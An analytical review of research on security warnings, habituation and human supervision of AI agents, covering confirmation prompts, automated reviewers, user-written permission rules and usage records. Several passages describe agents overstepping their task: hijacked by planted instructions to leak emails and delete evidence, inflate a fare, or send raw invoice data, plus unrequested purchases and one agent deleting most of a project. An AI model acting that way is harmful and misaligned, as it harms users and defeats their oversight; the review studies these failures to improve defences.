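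False alarms probably explain much of the gap between malware and certificate warnings. Google's list of dangerous sites, which both browsers used, was almost always right. Certificate warnings often came from a badly configured server, and earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false one. Many people who ignored certificate warnings therefore made the right choice, as Herley had argued.

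How often users saw each warning explains less of that gap. Copies of Chrome that displayed any certificate warnings displayed an average of 3.7 during the study, compared with 2.8 for malware warnings. That difference is small compared with the difference in click-through rates, which were 70 percent for certificate warnings and 23 percent for malware warnings.

Fatigue may matter more among certificate warnings. Chrome users clicked through 81.8 percent of warnings about certificates from an unknown issuer, the most common type, but only 57.4 percent of warnings about expired certificates, which were about a third as common. They also clicked through the unknown-issuer warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with fatigue, although an expired certificate may also surprise users more because the site used to work.

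The two browsers' click-through rates differ partly because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times, clicking through any warning that appears. Firefox would record a click-through rate of 50 percent and Chrome a rate of 90 percent.

Requiring an extra click did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed their warnings more often. Most people seem to have made up their minds before the first click. About half of those who clicked through a certificate warning in Chrome did so within 1.5 seconds. Users clicked "Help me understand" for more information on only 1.6 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings.

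Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, but it is a reason to doubt that the enthusiasts who try agentic browsers first will be the best at supervising them.

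### Obedience without understanding

Google then tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), replaced the technical text with a short message under the heading "Your connection is not private". To favour the safe choice, they also made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the link to the site behind "Advanced".

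The researchers tested the new warning text in one-question surveys, which drew 7,537 responses. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2 percent correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 37.7 percent for Chrome's old text. The only other option was that the computer might get malware, so random guessing would have produced about the same score as the new text. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website, and most people chose everything on the list, including their friends' photos.

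In the summer of 2014, the team randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to different warnings.

| Text | Design | Warnings shown | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference, but the new design raised obedience by 26 percentage points. When Google released the grey version to all Chrome users, obedience rose from 37 to 62 percent and was still 61 percent several months later. Novelty alone doesn't explain the improvement, although most users saw at most one certificate warning a month and so had little chance to get used to the new design.

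Because the researchers couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, the 62 percent doesn't measure how often the warning stopped one. Some of the people who obeyed it left a safe page. The design also protected people without helping them decide, which matters if a vendor wants to treat a click as consent. A vendor could use the same technique to make "Allow" the bright blue button, and many people would probably press it.

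### How quickly attention fades

A group led by researchers at Brigham Young University studied habituation more directly, by measuring people's brain activity as they looked at repeated security warnings. They used functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, 2020).

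A weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean a worse decision. People may need less effort to recognise something familiar, and according to Temple University's summary of the research (2017), the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything. To show that habituation is a security problem, researchers also had to measure what people did.

Two studies tested whether habituation to warnings lasts longer than one session. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, ran a five-day experiment and found that habituation continued across the week. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed Android apps. Participants obeyed the permission warnings substantially less often as the weeks went on.

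Fudzilla's *Technology proves no one reads security warnings* quotes the 2018 study as reporting "a recovery effect of attention", which suggests that a break from a warning restores some attention to it. But any recovery in the three-week experiment was too small to stop people from obeying warnings less over time.

The researchers' "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time, held people's attention better throughout the five-day experiment. In the three-week experiment, obedience to them fell more slowly and was still high at the end. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), slight changes in appearance led people to notice and obey warnings "20 percent more of the time".

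Three weeks of installing apps is a much milder test than months of approving an agent's actions. Reading prompts with renewed attention also takes time. In the earlier example, the time the user spent reading every prompt carefully was worth far more than the expected loss from hijackings, so prompts that kept changing would make sense only if the risk were greater or the prompts much rarer.

### Notices about AI risks

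*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, September 2026) tested a newer kind of warning. Forty-five frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude installed a browser extension in which a separate model checked each of the chatbot's responses for problems such as invented facts and unjustified confidence. During the first week, the extension recorded the problems without displaying them. During the second, it displayed a notice below each flagged response, but it never blocked anything.

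Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the notices had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed much less. In the first week, when they could not see the notices, participants asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7 percent of the responses the model had flagged. In the second week, when they could see the notices, they did so after 10.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

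Participants reported less checking in the second week, although only the drop in how often they sought other viewpoints was significant. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that some people may have relied on the extension to check for them. Several participants took "No issues detected" to mean a response was accurate, when it only meant the model hadn't found any of the problems on its list. This resembles risk compensation, since a reassuring notice could make people less careful about problems it doesn't cover.

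Evidence that the effect lasted is weak. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 participants said they verified responses more than before, 17 said about the same, and 2 said less. The researchers didn't record what people did during that period, and the logs showed that people who had just described themselves as more aware had barely changed their behaviour. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating the notices, so they had a reason to read them that ordinary users wouldn't have. One week of visible notices was too short to show whether attention would fade.

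The extension flagged 44 percent of responses in the second week, mostly for minor problems. Of the notices they rated, participants found about a third unhelpful. Notices this frequent are hard to take seriously for long.

### What separates a warning people obey from one they ignore

Four features account for most of the differences in this research, and an agent's confirmation prompt does worse than a malware warning on all four.

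| | Malware warning | Certificate warning | Android permission screen, 2011 | Agent's confirmation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Occasional | Once a month or less for most people | Nearly every new app | Possibly several per task |
| False alarms | Almost none | Common | Many permissions carried no clear risk | Almost every action is harmless |
| Clear recommendation | Leave the site | Leave, much clearer after 2014 | None | Hard to give |
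| Easy safe option | Use another site | Harder if the user needs that site | Give up the app | Stop, or do the step by hand |

The user in the example sees 200 prompts a week. A Chrome user who saw one certificate warning a month would need more than 16 years to see that many. The success of Google's redesign could be a guide to how people would treat them only if the prompts were far rarer.

The false alarm rate is even higher. If one task in 100,000 ends in a hijacking, each hijacking triggers one prompt, and tasks average ten prompts each, then about one prompt in a million concerns a harmful action. A vendor can raise that share by asking only about actions that are unusual or hard to undo, but must first decide which actions qualify.

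The redesigned certificate warning worked because Google was willing to recommend that everyone leave the site, including people who saw the warning because of a false alarm. An agentic browser can't sensibly recommend refusing every purchase, because the user probably asked for the purchase. It could give useful advice only when it had some evidence that something was wrong, such as a payment to a company the user never mentioned.

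Refusing also has to be easy. Someone who leaves a malware site can usually find what they wanted elsewhere, but someone who refuses the last step of a restaurant booking loses the booking. A prompt could offer alternatives, such as finishing the booking by hand or continuing without the stored payment card. Otherwise, people will feel pressure to approve actions they doubt, much as Android users had to accept every permission or go without the app.

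Even attentive users can approve an unsafe action if the prompt doesn't show them what is wrong. A malware warning identifies the danger, but a confirmation prompt may describe only the agent's next step, and the harm may depend on something the agent did earlier. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people who saw a conventional prompt of this kind approved 55 percent of unsafe requests.

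## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

In several recent experiments, people had to notice or refuse an AI agent's harmful actions. When participants approved or refused actions directly, their catch rates ranged from about 5% to 75%. An agentic browser that relies on confirmation prompts would be fairly safe at the highest rate but almost unprotected at the lowest.

The share of harmful actions that people catch means little by itself, since someone who refused every action would catch them all. The most useful experiments therefore also measured how many harmless actions people refused.

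### People who weren't expecting an attack

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with AI agents that the researchers had set up so that attacks on them would succeed. Each person did three of nine tasks, and nobody told them the study was about security. In one task, an email agent followed instructions in a planted message, sent the attacker personal information from other emails, and then deleted the message and its reply. In another, an agent comparing rides added $10 to one company's fare so that its competitor looked cheaper.

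The researchers gave each participant one of three safeguards: a single notice at the start, a reminder with every response, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious and stayed until they acknowledged it. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

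| Safeguard | Everyone | Technical experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The paper's text gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. The tables are probably right, because only their numbers produce the reported overall rate of 14.1 percent. But random assignment to three equal groups would almost never divide people that unevenly, so the groups may have differed in more than their safeguards.

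The percentages also seem to be shares of tasks, although the paper describes them as shares of participants. Of the 303 participants, 85 noticed something at least once. That is 28 percent, higher than the percentage given for any of the three groups.

People noticed nothing in three tasks out of four with the interrupting alert, even though it appeared when something really was wrong. The alert helped most when they could easily check the agent's work. With the alert instead of the notice, the share who noticed a problem rose from 6 to 40 percent for cover letters and from 10 to 50 percent for web searches, but only from 9 to 15 percent for email and from 8 to 15 percent for travel. Each alert figure probably comes from about 20 people, but it makes sense that people can spot an odd word in a letter more easily than an email the agent has deleted.

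Li and colleagues conclude that expertise can make people more vulnerable, because experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and do not question its methods. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1 percent of other participants. In a task about judging someone's code, 9.1 percent of experts noticed, compared with 13.5 percent of the others.

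However, the overall gaps between experts and others are only three or four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also directed people with relevant backgrounds to the coding and medical tasks, so the two groups didn't do the same mix of work. The safer conclusion is that expertise didn't help. People who felt sure they could spot an AI system's mistakes also noticed about as many attacks as people who weren't sure.

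Warnings often raised trust among people who missed the attack. One participant said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Such people seem to have taken the warnings as a sign of a well-run system, although the warnings were meant to make them look for a problem. If users of agentic browsers react in the same way, a vendor that adds warnings could encourage them to delegate more, as the theory of risk compensation predicts. However, Li and colleagues measured only what people said about their trust, not what they would let an agent do.

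People can also notice something odd without stopping it. Anthropic measured refusals directly in a study published in August 2026. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one confirmation prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage.

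143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's totals are enough to calculate how often the testers and the reviewer agreed.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of them. Having a person check everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent.

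The testers' catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's stayed the same. Habituation would produce this pattern, and earlier experiments with repeated security warnings found a similar decline. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. The early rate was already low, so most of the failures had little to do with how many prompts people had seen that day.

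Anthropic sells the reviewer and used this study to support making it the default, so it had an interest in the result. It also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused, and a reviewer can reach a high catch rate by blocking nearly everything. An earlier version of the reviewer probably didn't do this. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 harmless actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went too far.

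The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so someone working on their own code might be more careful. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the decision comes back to the user

Most people who use an agentic browser will never approve a programming command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach, and included buying $12 travel insurance and reading the user's bank transactions.

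One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Case by case | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
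| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who decided case by case (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They blocked about 15 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

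The rules protected people so poorly because most of them, 114 of the 140 that people wrote, only required the assistant to ask first, and people usually agreed when it asked. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Users had personally approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the user is in the middle of something. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it, perhaps because they couldn't know what the assistant would need later. People also changed their minds in 24 of 56 cases, approving an action they had ruled out before the task.

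It isn't clear why people who had written rules agreed to so much more. Those who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't get prompts about it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But that can't be the whole explanation, because if this group had been as cautious as the people who decided case by case, about 99 of its 245 overreach actions would have gone ahead, rather than 148. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already been careful, although they didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

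Automated review did not beat people in this study, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. The difference is that Yan's reviewer could only allow an action or ask the user about it, not block it. It asked about all seven overreach actions, and users approved them 46 percent of the time. If it had blocked the actions it was unsure about, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including a $35 ride to the airport.

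Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people stricter either. With automated review, they spent an average of 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for people who saw all 18, but they blocked slightly less overreach. They may have taken longer partly because the decisions were harder, since the automated reviewer had already handled many of the easy ones.

An agent can also run into designs meant to manipulate people, often called dark patterns. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of them on 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause the recording or skip the task, and letting the recording continue counted as approval. The researchers didn't tell them that every page contained a dark pattern.

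Working without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising the agent avoided each of those 11 at least 90 percent of the time, which isn't surprising, since the agent was already avoiding them. The results for the other five were much more mixed.

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
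|---|---|---|
| Harmful option already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In the paper's table of results, people did better as supervisors on ten of the 16 designs, equally well on four and worse on two. The text instead gives 14 as the number on which they did better. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the apparent decline for registration is a difference of roughly one person.

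Supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulation but didn't make them better at recognising it. They often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They reported noticing no manipulation 59 percent of the time when working alone and 66 percent of the time when supervising. Their attention followed what the agent was doing, and one participant said of the products it hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones".

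Stopping at the first surprise is a good habit, but these participants lost nothing by doing it, and a hijacked agent may not do anything visibly surprising.

### Better evidence for the reviewer

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better evidence would help people spot harm that an ordinary prompt doesn't show. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine.

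The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and split them into four groups of 20, each of which saw a different version of the confirmation prompt. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
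| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The researchers call the last version a consent ledger. In the invoice example, it showed people that the file came from raw invoice data and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It displayed this beside the user's original instruction and left people to decide whether the two conflicted.

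Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same information better was associated with a further drop of 7.9 percentage points in harmful approvals after adjustment. But the 95 percent interval ran from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the new layout may not have helped. The researchers also hadn't preregistered their analysis. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log.

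People spent about twice as long on each request with the ledger as with the ordinary prompt and rated the work as considerably more demanding. They also refused more harmless requests, which suggests that part of the gain came from people being more suspicious in general.

The ledger's statements were always correct in this experiment, whereas a real product would need software to work out what each action would do. The researchers built a monitor to do this and tested it separately. It flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions. When it could block actions without asking anyone, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the number of harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100. Software that can reliably produce the evidence a person needs may also be able to make many of the decisions.

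### Why the catch rates differ so much

The four studies with attacks or overreach gave people very different reasons to be suspicious.

| Study | Share of harmful actions | What participants thought they were doing | What counted as a catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a whole session | Taking part in a coding study | Refusing the command | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | One attack in each of three tasks | Doing ordinary work with an agent | Reporting something unusual afterwards | 8.6% to 25.0% |
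| Yan, case by case | 7 of 18 | Supervising a new assistant | Refusing the action | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | Reviewing an agent's requests | Refusing the request | 45.0% to 75.8% |

People refused harmful requests most often in the studies where such requests were common. Someone who has already refused three suspicious requests has more reason to examine the next one than someone who has approved 50 harmless commands and can reasonably expect another.

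Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this effect in *Hacking The Human*. Their participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because software that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. Even 1 percent is far higher than the rate of one prompt in a million in the earlier example.

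How participants understood their job probably mattered too. Yan told people to decide as if they were supervising a new assistant, and Hossain's volunteers only reviewed requests. But the testers in Anthropic's study had code to work on, and the people in Li's study had tasks to finish. One of Li's participants said they had been "more focused on solving problems". Users of agentic browsers also usually have something to do besides supervising the agent.

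Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands, while Yan's participants often refused minor purchases, so the seriousness of the harm doesn't explain the pattern. Seriousness did seem to matter within Yan's study, where 88 percent of the people deciding case by case approved an unnecessary call to the airport but only 21 percent approved a public post about the trip. Without the airport call, that group's catch rate rises from 60 to 68 percent. A plain description such as "read your private messages" is also easier to judge than a line of code.

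Some approvals may not have been mistakes. A person could be glad that the assistant thought of travel insurance they hadn't asked for. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A study that labels every unrequested action as harmful will therefore make people look somewhat more careless than they are.

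None of the participants could lose their own money or data. People might take more care with a real bank account, but they might also take less care at home, where no researcher is watching. The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each difference matters. For an agentic browser, the results from Anthropic and from Li and colleagues are probably the better guide, because harmful actions were rarer in those studies and people had other work to do. Browser users may do somewhat better than Anthropic's testers when a prompt concerns a familiar action, such as a purchase.

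### One harmful request in a thousand

The ordinary prompt in Hossain's study caught 45 percent of harmful requests and led people to refuse 8.3 percent of harmless ones. That may sound like reasonable protection, but it looks much worse when harmful requests are rare. If a user gets 1,000 prompts and only one is harmful, the same rates give

999 × 0.083 ≈ 83 harmless actions refused

1 × 0.45 = 0.45 harmful actions caught

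The user would refuse about 83 harmless actions and still have a 55 percent chance of approving the harmful one. On average, about one refusal in 186 would be correct.

The same calculation is possible for the consent ledger and, more roughly, for the earlier version of Anthropic's automated reviewer.

| Reviewer | Harmless actions refused | Chance that the harmful action gets through | User's time for 1,000 prompts |
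|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the ordinary prompt | 83 | 55% | 4.5 hours |
| Person with the consent ledger | 142 | 24% | 9.2 hours |
| Automated reviewer, earlier version | 4 | 17% | None |

With the ledger, the user would catch more harmful actions than with the ordinary prompt, but would still refuse about 185 harmless actions for every harmful one caught. The automated reviewer's figures come from coding work, and its 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Even at 30 percent, it would miss fewer harmful actions than a person using the ordinary prompt and refuse far fewer harmless ones.

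The hypothetical user from earlier sees 200 prompts a week, or 1,000 in five weeks. With the ordinary prompt, they would refuse about 17 harmless actions a week, and each time they would have to do the step by hand or ask the agent to try again. They would soon learn that their refusals were almost always wrong. Most people would then approve more requests, which would save time but make them more likely to approve the harmful one.

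Whether reading the prompts is worthwhile depends on how often one is harmful. At $20 an hour, reading 1,000 ordinary prompts takes $91 of the user's time. If one of them would cause a $2,000 loss, a 45 percent chance of catching it is worth $900, so reading them is worthwhile. The break-even point is about one harmful prompt in 10,000, not counting the trouble caused by needless refusals.

These calculations assume that human reviewers stay as alert as they were when half the requests were harmful, which is a generous assumption. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the user's catch rate falls to 5 percent, like that of Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts. Reading all the prompts at the same pace would still take $91 worth of time but would prevent an average loss of only $100.

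## Usage records: what people do with deployed agents

Perplexity has published the first large-scale record of what people do with an agentic browser. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of requests made in Perplexity's Comet browser between July 9 and October 22, 2025. They counted a request as agentic if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar. All but one of the researchers worked for Perplexity.

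### Who uses agentic browsers

Perplexity first offered Comet to subscribers who paid $200 a month and to some people on a waiting list. Subscribers at $20 a month began to get access in August, and everyone else could use it from October 2. The average user with access from the start made nine times as many agentic requests as the average user who got access in October, but over 15 weeks rather than three. Per day of access, the early users made a little under twice as many.

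People who worked in digital technology made up 28 percent of those who tried the agent, and use was much more common in richer countries. In a November 2025 survey of Comet users, the typical respondent was a man aged 35 or older with a full-time job in the technology industry.

More recent user numbers are incomplete. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists 6 million users for Claude for Chrome and 2.4 million paying users for Comet. It gives the same figure, 50 million paying users, for Atlas and OpenAI's separate ChatGPT Agent, so this is probably a count of people who pay for ChatGPT. Chrome had 3 billion users when Comet became free, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity makes its Comet browser free, taking aim at Chrome*, but that doesn't indicate how many have let Gemini act for them.

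### What people hand over to the browser

Personal tasks accounted for 55 percent of agentic requests in Comet, work for 30 percent and education for 16 percent. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4 percent. Tasks that involved accounts, messages or money had these shares:

| What the agent did | Share of agentic requests |
|---|---|
| Searched for or filtered products | 6.4% |
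| Managed account settings or profiles | 4.3% |
| Searched or filtered emails | 2.8% |
| Registered for or logged in to an account | 2.3% |
| Put products in a shopping cart | 1.8% |
| Sent emails | 0.6% |
| Booked flights or other transport | 0.3% |
| Summarised or analysed banking information | 0.3% |
| Bought or sold stocks | 0.2% |

Yang and colleagues don't report how many requests involved a signed-in account, but about 35 percent probably touched a personal or work account. That is the combined share of services people normally sign in to: Google's document services (12.0 percent), email (11.2 percent), LinkedIn (9.4 percent) and messaging services (2.5 percent). The true share is likely to be higher, since this sum leaves out shops, social networks and course websites.

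The share for email websites is about twice the share of requests that the researchers classed as email management, so the agent seems to have often opened an inbox for some other purpose. This would expose it to any messages strangers had sent.

People rarely had the agent spend money. Purchases, bookings and stock trades together made up at most about 1.3 percent of requests. This low share isn't clear evidence of caution. Users may have deliberately kept the final step of a transaction for themselves, but people who shop without an agent also look at far more products than they buy.

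The study probably missed many of the most cautious people. Yang and colleagues excluded anyone who had deleted their account during the period or opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training. They also excluded business customers and requests in Comet's incognito mode.

Across AI agents in general, people increasingly choose tools that can change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software. Tools that can make changes rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Downloads don't show whether anyone ran the tool afterwards, and 90 percent of them were for software development.

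### Whether publicised flaws reduce use

The published records can't show whether people used agentic browsers less after hearing about their flaws. The Comet data end in October 2025, while Perplexity was still widening access, so new users could easily have hidden the loss of worried ones. The study's graphs also show running totals, which don't fall when people leave. The more recent figures are single counts with nothing earlier to compare them to.

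Even a clear fall in use would not necessarily mean that users were worried about security. Perplexity's monthly users in India fell from 22 million in October 2025 to nearly 14 million in July 2026, according to a blog post by the software vendor Airefs, but the end of a promotion may have contributed. A telecom company's offer of a free Perplexity subscription had closed to new customers in January. These figures cover all of Perplexity's products. Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* estimates about 100 million monthly users worldwide, also across all products.

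A browser vendor could use its own records to test how disclosing a vulnerability affects use. It would need to compare the change in daily use after the disclosure with the change in a similar browser that wasn't affected, over a period when neither product changed its price or access. It should also check what the remaining users did, since some might keep using the browser but sign out of their email in it.

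The spread of OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Pochampally and colleagues' students tried, shows that a known flaw doesn't deter everyone. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) counted 167,963 agents registered on Moltbook, a website where OpenClaw agents post and comment, in January and February 2026, only weeks after OpenAI warned that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

However, that count is a poor measure of how many people use OpenClaw, because one person can register many agents and many OpenClaw users may never have visited Moltbook. The site had only 23,980 posts, so at least six out of seven registered agents had never started one. The count also doesn't show how many owners knew about prompt injection, or how many people had heard about it and stayed away.

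### What Claude Code users approve

The most detailed record of approvals comes from Claude Code. For most of the period covered here, it asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic has published several figures on how users responded.

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved, early 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts that users approved, August 2026 | 97% |
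| Plans that users rejected, August 2026 | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |

A shell command is a typed instruction that can do almost anything on the computer that the user can, including deleting files and sending data elsewhere. A standing rule lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed something nearly equivalent, such as any program written in Python. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost any command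 without asking. If they are shares of those with rules, about half did.

Many users set up blanket rules for convenience, according to Anthropic's account of how it built its automated reviewer. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about a percentage point a week.

The 97 percent approval rate leaves out the most permissive decisions, because users get no prompt when a standing rule covers the command or when prompts are off. The share of all the agent's actions that went ahead without a refusal must therefore have been higher. The 62 percent figure could make users look more reckless than they are, because it includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once. Three-quarters of sessions still started with some form of checking in place.

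### More freedom with experience

Claude Code users tend to give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 Anthropic study of this pattern. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the figure was over 40 percent among people who had reached 750 sessions.

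Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work that follows one instruction. A summary of the findings in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes users who stop reviewing each action and instead step in when needed.

That could be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but the higher interruption rate is only weak evidence of closer attention. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while users who have turned prompts off have to interrupt it. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn, which gives the user more to object to. Interrupting works only if the user sees the problem in time, and a password may be stolen within a second.

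The experienced users were also unusually active. The analysis covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged nearly five a day. People who quit after losing work to the agent would not have got that far. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore come from who stayed rather than people changing their minds.

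The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users gradually came to trust the agent, and that some may have changed the default settings to suit themselves once they knew the product.

### When approvals go wrong

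In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports covered 13 products, and most came from GitHub. Confirmed harm appeared in 158 of them. The rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused any known damage.

Problems with the user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user got a prompt that didn't explain what would happen, and a few reports involved both problems. In one report, the agent asked permission to run a file called "setup.py", which looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the file to run. In another, a user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate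 files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

The 80 reports don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than manual approval. They make up 28 percent of the total, which is close to the 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions that started with prompts off. But the two figures aren't comparable, because they come from different products and periods, and sessions without prompts may be longer or involve riskier work. People also don't report every accident, especially if they feel they caused it.

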